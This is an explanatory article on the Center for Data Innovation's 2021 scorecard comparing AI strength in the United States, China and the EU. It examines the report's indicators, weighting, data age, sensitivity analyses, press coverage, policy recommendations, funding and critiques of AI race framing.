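# "Who Is Winning the AI Race?": the Center for Data Innovation's 2021 scorecard of the United States, China and the European Union

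## What did the report measure, and what did it find?

The Center for Data Innovation is a research group within the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a nonprofit technology policy think tank in Washington. On 25 January 2021, the Center published *Who Is Winning the AI Race?* by lead author Daniel Castro, who directed the Center and was a vice president of ITIF, and Michael McLaughlin, a research analyst at the Center. The report compared the United States, China and the European Union in artificial intelligence by dividing 100 points among them. The United States received 44.6 points, China 32.0 and the EU 23.3.

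The 2021 report updated Castro, McLaughlin and Chivot (2019), *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, which compared the same regions in August 2019 with nearly the same method and gave the United States 44.2 points, China 32.3 and the EU 23.5. The 2019 report used 30 indicators, which are measured quantities such as the number of AI papers. The 2021 report used new data for 15 of them, kept the old figures and scores for the other 15, and added one new indicator.

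The report counts the United Kingdom as part of the European Union, although Britain had left on 31 January 2020, a year before publication. Castro and McLaughlin kept it in so that readers could compare the new figures with the old. In these figures, British firms received 57 per cent of the venture capital and private equity that went to EU AI firms in 2019, and five of the 14 EU companies designing AI chips were British.

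### What the authors counted

Statisticians have no standard industrial category for companies that develop AI, so even counting them is hard. "Who Is Winning the AI Race?" therefore uses indirect measures, grouped into six categories, each worth a fixed share of the 100 total points.

Development and data carry 25 points each, together half of the total. "Development" covers companies, start-ups and their funding, which the authors regard as the groundwork for an industry that keeps innovating. Its seven indicators include venture capital and private equity funding for AI firms, estimated for 2019 at $14.3 billion in the United States, $5.6 billion in China and $3.2 billion in the EU. Another indicator is the number of AI firms that have raised at least $1 million, with 2,130 in the United States, 398 in China and 890 in the EU. The category also counts AI patents filed under the Patent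 Cooperation Treaty, an international filing system. Applicants filed 1,863 in the United States, 1,085 in China and 1,074 in the EU over a period starting in 1960.

The report includes a data category because machine learning needs data, and more and better data opens up more uses. Castro and McLaughlin acknowledge that there is no straightforward way to measure how much data is available for AI in a given place, so they count activity that generates data. China had 449 million fixed broadband subscriptions in 2019, the EU 184 million and the United States 114 million. About 577 million people in China paid in shops with their phones, compared with 64 million in the United States and about 52 million in the EU. Castro and McLaughlin try to measure AI developers' access to data separately, using rankings of factors such as regulatory barriers and the sharing of health records.

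Talent and research are worth 15 points each. The report includes talent because a region with enough skilled people can build and deploy AI systems, attract companies and staff its universities with people to teach the next cohort. It counts as an AI researcher anyone who published a journal article or had a patent on an AI topic between 2007 and 2017. By that definition the EU led with an estimated 43,064 researchers, followed by the United States with 28,536 and China with 18,232. Among people who published at 21 leading AI conferences in 2018, the United States led with 10,295, followed by the EU with 4,840 and China with 2,525. Castro and colleagues explain that Element AI, the start-up that gathered the conference figures, assigned each researcher to the country where their employer had its headquarters, so someone working for Microsoft in Beijing would count as American.

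The report includes research because it widens what AI can do and helps a country with its own problems and industries. China published the most AI papers in 2018 (24,929, compared with 20,418 from the EU and 16,233 from the United States). The United States led on field-weighted citation impact, which compares how often other researchers cite a region's papers with how often they cite similar papers worldwide. It scored 1.4, the EU 1.1 and China 0.8, against a world average of 1. The category also includes research and development spending by large software and computer services firms. In 2019, American firms spent $124.5 billion, Chinese firms $23.7 billion and European firms $14.6 billion. These figures cover all research and development, since firms seldom report what they spend on AI alone.

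The one new indicator, download impact, belongs to this category. It is similar to citation impact but measures how often people download a region's papers. The methodology text names citation impact as the new indicator, but the 2019 report already included it, and an endnote makes clear that download impact is the addition. Its two points came from reducing the weights of three other research indicators.

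The remaining categories, hardware and adoption, were worth 10 points each. The argument for including hardware is that a country that makes its own chips is less vulnerable to trade disputes like the one then under way between the United States and China. The report found 62 firms designing AI chips in the United States, 29 in China and 14 in the EU. Of the world's 15 largest semiconductor companies by sales, eight were American, one was European and none was Chinese.

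Castro and colleagues argue that adoption matters because organisations that use AI learn how to make it work, and because their demand gives domestic developers customers. The category has only two indicators, worth five points each, and both come from a 2018 survey of managers by the Boston Consulting Group. In China 32 per cent of firms were adopting AI, compared with 22 per cent in the United States and an estimated 18 per cent in the EU. To get absolute numbers, Castro and colleagues multiplied these percentages by each region's labour force. This turned China's lead of ten percentage points over the United States into an estimated 252 million workers against 36 million. They concede in an endnote that they did not know how well the survey's mix of large and small firms matched the real one.

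### How a figure becomes a score

Each indicator has a weight, the number of points it can distribute. Most weights lie between 2 and 5, and the authors set them by their own judgement of what matters most for national success in AI. A region then receives points in proportion to its share of the three-way total:

points = weight × region's value ÷ (China's value + EU's value + US value)

Castro and McLaughlin illustrate this with supercomputers. Of the 500 fastest machines in the world, as ranked by the TOP500 list, they counted 214 in China, 91 in the EU and 113 in the United States, a total of 418. China's share is 214 ÷ 418, or 0.51; the EU has 0.22 and the United States 0.27. The indicator has a weight of 2, so China gets 1.02 points, the EU 0.44 and the United States 0.54. The list's publisher, TOP500 (2020), gave the Chinese total as 212, but using that figure leaves all three scores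 the same to two decimal places.

The report scores venture funding the same way, with a weight of 5. Funding across the three totals about $23.2 billion, of which the United States has 62 per cent, China 24 per cent and the EU 14 per cent. Multiplying each share by 5 gives them 3.1, 1.2 and 0.7 points. Adding up the points for all seven development indicators gives 15.5 for the United States, 5.4 for the EU and 4.1 for China, which matches the published category scores.

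For four of the data indicators the authors had no comparable figures. Here they weighed what evidence they could find, ranked the regions, and gave 3 to the first, 2 to the second and 1 to the third. These numbers then go through the same formula. They always add up to 6, so first place earns half of the available points, second place a third, and last place a sixth. (The appendix of the 2021 update lists them under the label "rank" although they are points, so a 3 there means first place. It is easy to read the wrong way round.)

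The web edition of the 2019 report, the Center for Data Innovation's *Who Is Winning the AI Race*, gives the evidence for the rankings. The United States came first for mapping data because detailed elevation data existed or was in progress for 45 per cent of its territory, while only six EU member states, with about 15 per cent of the EU's area, offered complete public coverage. China came last because it required a licence for all mapping and only 14 Chinese organisations held one. For genetic data, the report considered sales of consumer testing kits (more than 15 million in the United States by 2017 and 300,000 in China) and bans on such tests in Germany and France.

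The ranking for regulatory barriers has a weight of 5, while the others have 2. The authors judged that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricted the collection and use of data more than American law did, and that China's rules were strict on paper but largely unenforced. China therefore received 2.5 points, the United States 1.7 and the EU 0.8. A reader who thinks public trust in AI, and therefore its use, depends on data protection might well reverse that order. The Center noted that removing this indicator does not change the overall order in the data category.

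### The results

| Category | Points available | China | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 25 | 4.1 | 5.4 | 15.5 |
| Data | 25 | 11.6 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Talent | 15 | 2.1 | 6.2 | 6.7 |
| Research | 15 | 4.1 | 3.7 | 7.2 |
| Hardware | 10 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 6.3 |
| Adoption | 10 | 7.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Published total | 100 | 32.0 | 23.3 | 44.6 |

(The rounded category scores add up to 31.9, 23.3 and 44.7, each within a tenth of the published total.)

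The United States comes first in four categories and China in two. The EU comes first in none, though it is close behind the United States in talent. It beats China in development and talent by a combined 5.4 points but finishes 8.7 points behind China overall, because China gets 19.3 of its 32.0 points from data and adoption. Research is the only category in which the order of the regions changed from 2019, with China overtaking the EU.

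All of these are absolute scores, calculated from totals, so size affects them. The report also gives scores adjusted for the size of the labour force. The published figures imply about 784 million workers in China, 251 million in the EU and 165 million in the United States. That works out to 2.7 supercomputers per 10 million workers in China, 3.6 in the EU and 6.8 in the United States, and China's supercomputer score falls from 1.02 points to about 0.41. Across all the indicators, the per-worker scores are 58.0 for the United States, 24.2 for the EU and 17.8 for China, so the EU moves up to second place.

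"Per worker" is a slightly loose name, because citation impact is already an average and does not change, most of the rankings stay as they were, and the report goes back to the survey percentages for adoption. China keeps its lead in adoption, with 4.7 points to 2.9 for the United States and 2.4 for the EU, but loses its lead in data, where the United States has 11.0 points, China 7.9 and the EU 6.1.

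Whether absolute scores or scores adjusted for size are the better guide depends on the question. The Center for Data Innovation noted in 2019 that someone modelling a city's traffic from phone locations needs data on a large proportion of its people, whereas someone developing a drug needs data on a large number of patients. The United States leads on both sets of scores, but the choice determines whether China or the EU comes second.

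### Shares of a fixed total

The formula divides a fixed number of points among the three regions, so each score is a weighted average of that region's shares, not a mark out of 100 like an exam result. An even split would give each region 33.3. The United States scored 44.6, and China, at 32.0, was just short of an even share. No region could reach 100, because first place in a ranking never brings more than half of the points.

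The scores do not measure how capable each region's AI is, and they do not reflect growth that all three regions share. For example, between the two reports the number of firms designing AI chips rose from 26 to 29 in China, from 12 to 14 in the EU and from 55 to 62 in the United States, but the points for that indicator stayed the same to one decimal place.

Countries outside the trio are left out of the calculation, which can produce odd results. One hardware indicator is each region's share of the combined computing power of the TOP500 machines. The EU's share was 17 per cent in both 2019 and 2020, but its score rose from 0.4 to 0.5 because China's share fell from 30 to 23 per cent and the American share from 38 to 28. Much of the lost share went to Japan, whose new Fugaku machine was by then the fastest in the world. According to TOP500, Japan's machines together outperformed China's.

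Between the two reports, software firms in China raised their research spending from 15 to 19 per cent of the American level, which Castro and McLaughlin count as China catching up. The gap narrowed in proportional terms but grew in dollars, from about $66 billion to about $101 billion.

### How the authors read it, and what they predicted

Castro and McLaughlin concluded that the United States still held a "substantial overall lead", that China had narrowed the gap in some important areas, and that the EU continued to fall behind. China's progress in those areas is not visible in the composite scores alone. The American lead over China grew from 11.9 points to 12.6, and China's score fell slightly more (0.3 points) than the EU's (0.2).

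The 2021 report measured progress by counting indicators. Among those with new data, China had reduced the American lead, or extended its own, in more than half, while the EU had gained on the United States in only slightly more than a quarter. A region can improve on many indicators and still lose points if it slips on one with a heavy weight, and the report cites venture funding as the kind of indicator that kept the United States ahead. The 2019 report had used funding for 2017 and 2018 together, and in 2017 Chinese AI firms had raised more than American ones. The 2021 report used 2019 alone, when Chinese firms raised about 40 per cent as much as American ones. China's points for this indicator fell from 2.0 to 1.2, more than its total score fell.

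In the press release *EU Drops Behind in the Global AI Race*, Castro (2021) illustrated the count of indicators by noting that China had nearly twice as many top-500 supercomputers as the United States. The 2019 report had already found the same ratio, with 219 Chinese machines and 116 American ones, and China had overtaken the United States some years earlier. A better example of Chinese progress since 2019 is research output, which rose from 15,199 papers in the 2019 report to 24,929 in the update.

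The authors concluded that unless both the EU and the United States changed their policies significantly, it was likely that the EU would stay behind the other two and that China would eventually close the gap with the United States. They called for regulation in the EU that was friendlier to innovation and a more active, funded national AI strategy in the United States. Elsewhere they were more cautious about China, writing that its steady progress "could eventually evaporate the U.S. lead". Castro repeated the firmer forecast to the press, saying that without such changes "it's likely China will eventually close the gap". The authors did not give a date or specify which measure would show that the gap had closed.

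## How much does the ranking depend on old data and the authors' choices?

The appendices list the inputs and weights, so readers can recalculate the scores and test how they change with different data or weights. The calculations in this section are this reference's own and apply the report's formula to those inputs. Recalculating the 2021 totals gives 44.7 points for the United States, 32.0 for China and 23.3 for the EU, each within a tenth of a point of the published figure. The arithmetic is sound, so any weakness lies in the inputs and the weights.

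### How old the data were

The 16 indicators with new data carry 45 of the 100 points. For the other 55, Castro and McLaughlin reused the figures and scores from 2019. The reused scores account for all the points for talent and adoption, 16 of the 25 for data, 12 of the 25 for development and 2 of the 10 for hardware. China's talent score would therefore have stayed at 2.1 even if its number of AI researchers had doubled between the two reports.

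Not all of the new data were recent. Only 12 points depend on 2020 figures: those for the number of well-funded AI firms, the two supercomputer indicators, chip sales and the number of firms designing AI chips. Another 23.5 points depend on 2019 figures, and the 9.5 points for papers, citations and downloads depend on 2018 figures.

The oldest inputs are in two data indicators, worth seven points together, that estimate how much data connected devices and organisations produce. Castro and McLaughlin took the market research firm International Data Corporation's estimates of all new data in each region in 2018 and multiplied them by each type's share in 2015. For connected devices, that share was 1 per cent in the United States, and the printed totals imply 2 per cent in China. A share that rounds to 1 per cent can be anything from 0.5 to 1.5 per cent, so the true value of the American figure,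 given as 69 million terabytes, could be anywhere from about 35 million to 100 million.

The old data do not seem to have produced the ranking. Scoring only the 16 indicators with new data, and rescaling to 100, gives the United States 48.2, China 30.5 and the EU 21.4. However, the old data limit any claim about change over time, because more than half of the score was fixed.

### Did China narrow the gap?

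The published American lead over China in the composite score grew from 11.9 points to 12.6. The table splits this lead by category. A minus sign in the first two columns means China was ahead.

| Category | US lead over China, 2019 | US lead over China, 2021 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 10.19 | 11.34 | +1.15 |
| Talent | 4.52 | 4.52 | 0 |
| Research | 4.02 | 3.09 | −0.93 |
| Hardware | 3.44 | 4.05 | +0.61 |
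| Adoption | −6.74 | −6.74 | 0 |
| Data | −3.50 | −3.59 | −0.09 |
| Total | 11.93 | 12.67 | +0.74 |

(The second decimal is there so that the columns add up. The inputs are not that precise.)

Venture funding alone added 1.36 points to the American lead, more than the whole change in the development category. This is partly because the update no longer counted 2017, when Castro and McLaughlin estimate that Chinese AI start-ups raised $8.1 billion and American ones $6.2 billion. That year was unusual because four deals of more than $500 million each made up over half of the Chinese total. If the update had pooled data from 2017 to 2019, the overall American lead would have stayed at 11.9 points.

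The growth in the lead therefore depends on which years of venture funding are counted. At most part of China's decline depends on that choice, since Chinese firms raised about half as much as American ones in 2018 and about two fifths as much in 2019. Venture funding fluctuates from year to year, so a single year is a weak basis for allocating five points. Either choice of years is defensible, but changing it between editions makes the totals hard to compare.

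The hardware change also comes from one indicator, the number of the world's 15 largest chip companies by sales that each region has. Between the reports, the United States went from six to eight, the EU from two to one and China from one to none. This added 0.67 points to the American lead, slightly more than the net change for the whole category. The 2019 count used sales from a single quarter, while the 2021 count used a full-year forecast.

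China's gain in research was 0.93 points, of which about 0.3 came from the new weights and the added download indicator. The remaining 0.6 came from new data, but the new publication figures are not directly comparable with the old ones. The 2019 report took its publication figures from the 2018 edition of the AI Index, Stanford University's annual survey of the field, and the update used the 2019 edition, which gives different figures for the same years. For 2017, the older edition has 15,199 Chinese papers and the newer one 16,455. China is already ahead of the EU in 2017 in the older edition, whereas Castro and McLaughlin write in the update that China overtook the EU only in 2018. Chinese output rose by 51 per cent from 2017 to 2018 in the newer edition, but the increase appears to be 64 per cent if the 2017 figure is taken from the 2019 report.

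Citation impact has the same problem. China's value for 2012 is 0.71 in the older series and 0.6 in the newer one, so the change of dataset may explain some of the American fall from 1.8 to 1.4 between the reports. In March 2021 the AI Index (2021) replaced its counts of peer-reviewed AI papers again, using an entirely new set of publications, and reported that the dataset's accuracy had risen from 80 to 84 per cent.

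The American lead grew even though, as the authors state, China gained on more than half of the updated indicators. Dividing the Chinese figure by the American one for each of the 15 updated indicators shows China gaining on ten and slipping on four, with one unchanged. (One of the ten, the number of supercomputers, barely changed.) But none of the gains reduced the American lead by more than about 0.2 points, while funding and chip sales together added two points to it. Counting indicators treats a Chinese rise from 12 to 15 firms among the top 100 software companies for research spending as equal to a halving of China's funding relative to America's.

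The per-worker scores slightly support Castro and McLaughlin's claim that China is closing the gap. By that measure, the American lead over China fell from 40.7 points to 40.2, which they mention. The half-point change is small, and revisions of the publication data alone could plausibly account for some of it. These numbers aren't enough to show that China is closing the gap, but it would be fair to say that China improved on most of the indicators with new data.

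### Where the inputs are weakest

Adoption is the most fragile category, and it supplies almost a quarter of China's points. The Boston Consulting Group surveyed more than 2,700 managers in seven countries. Multiplying the survey's percentages by a region's entire labour force assumes that the share of workers employed by firms adopting AI equals those firms' share of all firms. It also applies the managers' answers to farmers, civil servants and the unemployed, who are also counted in the labour force. In 2019 Castro and McLaughlin used the resulting worker counts for the scores but were wary enough of them to leave them out of their tables, whereas the update prints them.

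The survey may well have the order right. Castro and McLaughlin cite another poll by the same consultancy in which 31 per cent of people in China said AI tools were already in use, compared with 24 per cent in the United States and between 15 and 20 per cent in four large European countries. But the multiplication turns a moderate lead into a very large one. Using the survey percentages directly, with everything else unchanged, cuts China's adoption score from 7.7 to 4.7 and its overall lead over the EU from 8.7 points to 4.4.

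The EU's adoption figures are estimates based on survey data from France, Germany and Austria, where 20, 20 and 13 per cent of firms were adopting AI. Castro and McLaughlin fitted a straight line relating these rates to the share of firms in each country that analysed big data, and used it to estimate a rate of 18 per cent for the EU as a whole. They report an R² of 0.99, which means the line accounts for 99 per cent of the variation in the three adoption rates. With so few points, a line can fit closely even when the underlying relationship is weak.

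Castro and McLaughlin could not do the same for firms piloting AI, because the rate was 29 per cent in all three countries. The American rate was also 29 per cent, but they set the EU's at about 26 per cent. They took 12 per cent off the American figure because a McKinsey analysis put European firms that far behind in big data and machine learning.

Similar estimates stand behind three of the EU's four talent figures. No source gave the number of AI researchers in the whole EU, so the authors estimated it from the number of papers, using a line fitted to 14 countries:

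researchers = 5.09 × papers + 1,562.5

For the EU's 8,157 papers, the fitted line gives about 43,000 researchers. Its R² is a respectable 0.87, but the 14 countries used to fit it each had fewer than 5,000 papers, so the EU lies well outside the range of the data. The estimate for top researchers (the top tenth by a standard citation index) uses only ten countries and has an R² of 0.56, so the number of papers leaves almost half of the variation between countries unexplained.

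The damage here is small. The five largest EU research nations had actual counts, which add up to 33,516 researchers, already more than the American 28,536. Their top researchers number 5,111, just below the American 5,158. Even if the other 23 member states had no AI researchers, the EU would lose only about half a point from its overall score.

Two of the development indicators probably overstate the United States' strength. One counts highly cited patent families (groups of patents covering one invention in several jurisdictions) going back to 1960. It assigns them to the office where applicants filed, so a German or Chinese company that filed in Washington added to the American total. The American office had 28,031, EU offices 2,985 and the Chinese office 691. Castro and McLaughlin reply that most applicants file first in the country where they live, which is reasonable, but six decades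 of filings are a poor measure of a race that they say began in the last few years. Leaving the indicator out reduces the American lead over China from 12.7 points to 10.4.

The other indicator is the number of AI firms with at least $1 million in funding, taken from Crunchbase, a commercial database of companies. By that count, the United States had almost eight such firms for each Chinese one in 2019. Castro and McLaughlin note that Tsinghua University in Beijing, which set no funding threshold, had counted 2,028 American AI firms and 1,011 Chinese ones, a ratio of about two to one. They also cite an analysis by the investment firm MMC Ventures, which found that AI was material to the offerings of only 60 per cent of the European companies labelled as AI firms on Crunchbase.

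The scorecard uses ranks for some indicators and actual numbers for others, which also produces odd results. Americans had bought at least fifty times as many genetic testing kits as people in China, but the indicator for genetic data uses ranks, so the United States gets 1.0 point and China 0.7. China had nine times as many people paying by phone as the United States, and that indicator uses actual numbers, so China gets 2.5 points and the United States 0.3. It is not obvious that phone payments should count for so much, since card payments also leave a record of the time, place and amount.

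### The regulatory indicator

The five points for regulatory barriers rest entirely on the authors' judgement. Castro and McLaughlin object that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets organisations collect only the data they need and bars them from reusing it for a new purpose. They argue that companies often cannot know in advance which data will prove valuable, and that much of the value comes from combining datasets collected for different reasons. These limits do hinder machine learning developers. The authors rely on what they call anecdotal evidence for the claim that Chinese companies face fewer restrictions than American ones.

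This reasoning is somewhat circular. The authors believe the regulation harms European AI and score the EU last because of it, and the 2019 report then recommends that the EU amend it. They reused the 2019 ranking in 2021 without revisiting it, although the 2019 report had said that a California privacy law would bring substantial restrictions from January 2020 and that China was drafting its own privacy law.

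The authors are right, though, that removing this indicator doesn't change the order in the data category. China then has 9.1 of the remaining 20 points, the United States 6.4 and the EU 4.5. Even reversing the indicator, so that the EU comes first and China last, leaves China ahead on data and changes the overall scores only to 44.7 for the United States, 30.3 for China and 25.0 for the EU. Someone who disagrees with the authors about privacy law, and therefore with this indicator, can still accept the ranking.

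### What happens when the weights change

Castro and McLaughlin do not show how they derived their weights. The next table shows the results other choices would have produced, with every row rescaled to 100.

| Version of the score | United States | China | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' weights, recalculated | 44.7 | 32.0 | 23.3 |
| Equal weight for each category | 43.3 | 34.1 | 22.6 |
| Equal weight for each indicator | 48.5 | 29.2 | 22.4 |
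| Without development | 38.9 | 37.2 | 23.9 |
| Without data | 48.8 | 27.2 | 24.0 |
| Survey percentages for adoption | 46.6 | 28.9 | 24.5 |
| Without adoption | 48.5 | 27.0 | 24.5 |
| Without adoption and mobile payments | 49.9 | 25.0 | 25.1 |

The United States comes first in every row. It also stays first if any one of talent, research or hardware is left out. China would pass it only if adoption counted for about 24 of the 100 points instead of 10, or data for about 60 instead of 25, with the other categories shrinking in proportion. Neither change seems a natural choice, especially the extra weight on adoption, because its inputs are so rough.

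The American lead of 12.6 points shrinks to less than two without the development category, because company counts, patents and venture funding supply most of it. Dropping hardware as well would put China first, with 39.4 points to 35.2. That is a harsh test, since it removes the two categories in which the United States does best, but a reader who considers start-up funding a poor measure of national strength in AI has little reason to rely on the 12.6-point lead.

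China's second place is much less secure than the United States' first. China stays second if any single category is removed, but without adoption it leads the EU by only 2.5 points, and without mobile payments as well the two are level. The two adoption indicators and the mobile payments indicator carry 13 points in total, and all three favor China because of its large population. China's dependence on size is also why the EU is ahead of it in the per-worker scores.

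One of the authors' choices, counting Britain as part of the EU, raises the EU's score. British firms received so much of the EU's AI funding that removing them would lower that score by almost 0.4 points on that indicator alone. For the EU without Britain, as it stood in January 2021, China's second place was therefore somewhat safer than the table suggests, and China would again be ahead of the EU in the last row.

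The United States' first place is firm, and its lead over the EU is even firmer. Whether China or the EU came second depends on how much credit to give for a large population, which can't be determined from the scorecard.

### What no indicator measures

None of the 31 indicators measures how good a region's AI systems are, although researchers already had ways to test this. Castro and McLaughlin mention a 2018 benchmark, a standard set of tests of how well AI systems understand language. Some systems matched human performance so quickly that the benchmark's creators had to release a harder version within a year. The report uses this to show how fast the field was moving, but doesn't consider which region's developers had built those systems.

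The indicators count things that help to produce good AI or tend to accompany it. Citation impact comes closest to measuring quality, but it is an average over tens of thousands of papers, so a single breakthrough would barely change it. The count of firms designing AI chips gives a start-up with one design the same weight as an established chip maker. Bitmain, a Chinese maker of chips for mining bitcoin, fits the definition of an AI chip designer because it had also developed an AI chip, although Castro and McLaughlin report that it earned only 0.1 per cent of its revenue outside cryptocurrency in the first half of 2018.

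If a laboratory in one of the three regions had trained a far better model than anyone else in 2020, its region would have earned points only through any resulting investment, citations and downloads. Most of those would have come too late for the scorecard's data.

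## How was the report received, and how was it used in arguments about an AI race?

Most readers of the press coverage learned the three totals but little about how Castro and McLaughlin had reached them. The news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) opened its story with the American lead, followed by China's rapid rise and the EU's lag. The story, which the South China Morning Post ran as *US leads world on artificial intelligence but China is catching up*, described the report as "based on 2020 data", though most of the data were older.

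The Next Web's *Brexit could help China and the US in the global AI race* (2021) opened with the EU falling further behind and losing more ground after Brexit. Castro and McLaughlin expected Britain's departure to weaken the EU, but Brexit did not affect their scores, which still counted Britain as a member.

AIwire's *U.S. Leads World in AI, But Here Comes China* also began with the American lead. Alex Woodie wrote that the United States had slightly extended that lead and that the authors had updated 15 indicators. He added that, according to the researchers, China could soon make much greater gains, but the report contains no such near-term forecast.

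AI Business' *US continues to lead in AI but China is closing the gap* also mentioned the 15 updated indicators, but then said China had gained on more than half of "the metrics", without limiting this to the updated ones. China gained on ten indicators, less than a third of all 31. None of the coverage found mentions that old data accounted for 55 of the 100 points.

### What the Center told the press

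In the release on the Center's website, Castro begins with the EU "faltering" before turning to the American lead, and says the EU's biggest challenge is that many Europeans do not trust AI. An article in the trade magazine Supply Chain Management Review repeats most of that release almost word for word, but it starts with the United States and instead quotes Castro as saying that the United States and the EU "need to pay attention to what China is doing and respond". The Next Web used the same line, which is not in the website's release, so the Center probably sent out a second version that led with the United States.

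The Center had staff in Washington and Brussels, and coverage of the 2019 report had similarly split between American and European concerns. BigDATAwire's *U.S., China Jockey for AI 'Lead'* (2019) quoted McLaughlin, who said the United States "should not rest on its laurels". The Irish site TechCentral.ie's *Europe lags China and US in AI* quoted Chivot on Europe's failure to turn its talent into AI development and adoption. Organisations often tailor releases to their readers, and both versions of the 2021 release gave the same totals.

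The claims about China are a bigger problem. In the website release, Castro says China is "getting closer to the United States and increasingly outpacing the European Union". Neither is true of the composite scores. The American lead over China grew, and China's lead over the EU fell from 8.8 points to 8.7. Castro also writes that China has been improving the quality of its research. In the report's figures, the citation impact of Chinese papers rose from 0.6 in 2012 to 0.9 in 2017, then fell to 0.8 in 2018, the latest year.

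Castro and McLaughlin are more careful in the report itself, where they write that the American lead grew slightly and that China "has not significantly reduced the gap". They also report two European gains that Castro left out of the release. Funding for EU AI firms rose from 13 per cent of the American level in 2016 to 22 per cent in 2019, and the citation impact of European papers had been increasing since 2015.

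### The policy recommendations

Some of the report's recommendations address gaps that the indicators measure. Castro and McLaughlin want EU member states to offer larger tax incentives for research and development, expand public research institutes and build more supercomputing centres. The EU came last in both software firms' research spending and the number of top-500 supercomputers, though the scorecard can't show whether these remedies would work.

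The advice to the United States has less to do with the scores. Castro and McLaughlin want Congress to raise the research tax credit, increase the cap on H-1B visas for skilled foreign workers, and fund more AI grants from the National Science Foundation (NSF) for professors who commit to staying in academia. But the United States already led in talent and research. For the tax credit, they rely on a 2020 ITIF report in which John Lester and Jacek Warda ranked American tax support for research 24th among 34 countries and found China's subsidy 2.7 times as generous. Chinese software firms still spent far less on research than American ones, so there is no evidence in the scorecard that the credit was holding American firms back.

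The case for visas and grants is better, but it comes from other research that the authors cite. Domestic AI graduates were more than twice as likely as international graduates to work for a small firm, probably in part because start-ups find it difficult and costly to sponsor a foreign employee. Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that students were less likely to start a business, and raised less money, after their professors left teaching.

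Castro and McLaughlin urge Congress to ensure that federal privacy legislation does not limit the collection and use of data for AI. They say policymakers who propose banning facial recognition or hiring algorithms, on the "misguided notion" that these are inherently biased, are "paving the way for China to take the lead". No indicator in the scorecard supports this advice. None covers either technology or bias, and the only one on privacy law, the ranking of regulatory barriers, records the authors' own judgement.

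The scorecard also doesn't support the report's claim that distrust of AI is Europe's biggest challenge, because no indicator measures trust. The report cites a European Commission white paper that lists risks such as opaque decisions and discrimination. The white paper shows that the Commission was worried about risks, but not that distrust had held European AI back.

The report's own case study suggests other causes. Craft, a company that sells data on supply chains, started in London and moved its headquarters to San Francisco because venture capital was easier to get there. Castro and McLaughlin also quote the investment firm Index Ventures, which blames weak demand from European businesses, and mention the appeal of a large American market with one legal system and one language. Regulation is part of Index's explanation, since it complains that European companies spend too much of their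 technology budgets on compliance, but looser data rules would do little about the other causes.

They welcome the provisions in the EU's proposed Data Governance Act for donating data and reusing public data, but object to its restrictions on transferring commercially sensitive data, citing a November 2020 Center article in which Chivot called the act a path to protectionism.

The most openly geopolitical recommendation concerns the Global Partnership on AI, a group launched by the G7 countries. Castro and McLaughlin write that its original mission was to align allied nations "to better compete with China on AI", and that the Biden administration should keep it from becoming an "EU-inspired project to globally regulate AI". Yet just before this, they describe the group as set up for the responsible development of AI, with work on research, training and commercialisation in line with democratic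 values, without mentioning competition with China.

### Who paid for it

Castro and McLaughlin thank the Center for Global Enterprise, a nonprofit that studies international business, for financial support but do not give the amount. The Hewlett Foundation's *Information Technology and Innovation Foundation* records a separate $100,000 grant to ITIF, made in November 2020 for two years of general support.

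ITIF names its larger donors but does not say how much each gave. In 2026, ITIF's *Our Supporters* listed donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year, including Alphabet, Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association and an entry for "Anonymous". Many of these companies would benefit from larger research credits, more visas and lighter data rules. The list does not cover donors in 2021, and there is no evidence that any donor influenced the scores. But the funding is relevant to judging the recommendations that the scores do not support.

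### Documented uses

Few uses of the scorecard are on record. Outside news coverage, the only direct reuse found of the 2021 update is Chinascope's *U.S. Leads in Global AI Race while China Is Closing the Gap*, a digest made up almost entirely of passages from the report. Brief searches of congressional, European Parliament and scholarly sources found no citations. Only news stories were found for the 2019 report, including those in BigDATAwire and TechCentral.ie and VentureBeat's *U.S. leads AI race with China closing fast and EU lagging*. A longer search might find more, but this evidence doesn't show that the scorecard had a major influence on policy.

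In May 2025 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing titled *Winning the AI Race*, and the White House used the same phrase for its AI strategy that July. The phrase was already common before the Center used it, so its adoption by officials is not a sign of the Center's influence.

### The dispute over race framing

The critics of race framing found for this report write about AI race comparisons in general and do not discuss this scorecard. James Kobielus, an analyst at the technology research firm Wikibon, wrote BigDATAwire's *Let's Accept That AI Leadership Is Everywhere* (2019) six months before the Center's first edition. Kobielus argued that developers everywhere used the same open-source tools and shared their results across borders, so any national lead would be temporary. He argued that counts of funding, start-ups, patents and research could not establish who was ahead, and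 that the proof would be a country whose AI products dominated world markets. BigDATAwire applied this objection to the Center's 2019 report in its story that August.

The objection to counts applies to the scorecard, because its development category consists entirely of counts. Kobielus's argument about equal access is weaker. He expected every country to have the latest chips, whereas Castro and McLaughlin included hardware because a trade dispute could cut off a country's supply. The United States was already restricting chip sales to China when they wrote the update.

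Chatham House, a London foreign policy institute, published a broader critique of AI rankings in April 2023, using the indexes from Oxford Insights, Stanford and Tortoise Media as examples. One complaint, that Oxford Insights gives very different indicators equal weight, does not apply to the Center, which weighted its indicators by judgement. Other complaints do apply, since the Center counted large and small AI firms alike and its adoption figures rely on managers' survey answers.

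Chatham House also objects that such rankings leave out factors such as press freedom, the rule of law and economic equality, which it considers necessary for AI that serves the common good. An index based on those factors would be very different from one that gives China the most points for regulation.

In *Is There an AI Cold War?* (2021), Joanna Bryson of the Hertie School in Berlin and Helena Malikova, a competition official at the European Commission, tested the idea of a two-sided contest. They took the companies that had registered at least two international patents in one AI-related class in 2019 and added up their patents and stock market values by region. On both measures the United States far exceeded China, the European Economic Area and the rest of the world put together. Europe had about as many patents as China, which agrees with the scorecard's count of international applications.

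Bryson and Malikova conclude that talk of an AI cold war exaggerates China's strength, and they suspect that some of it is meant to disrupt EU regulation. They saw such claims spreading in the months before December 2020, when the EU announced new rules for digital services and markets. The Center's report places the United States well ahead of China and the EU, so it does not depict two equal powers. But its advice on the Global Partnership on AI, to compete with China and avoid European-style regulation, closely resembles the argument Bryson and Malikova describe.

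They acknowledge that their own measures are rough. Their market values leave out Huawei because it is not publicly listed. They also exclude public research institutes, which probably lowers China's patent count. Kobielus notes that government institutes do much more of the AI research in China than in the United States or Europe.

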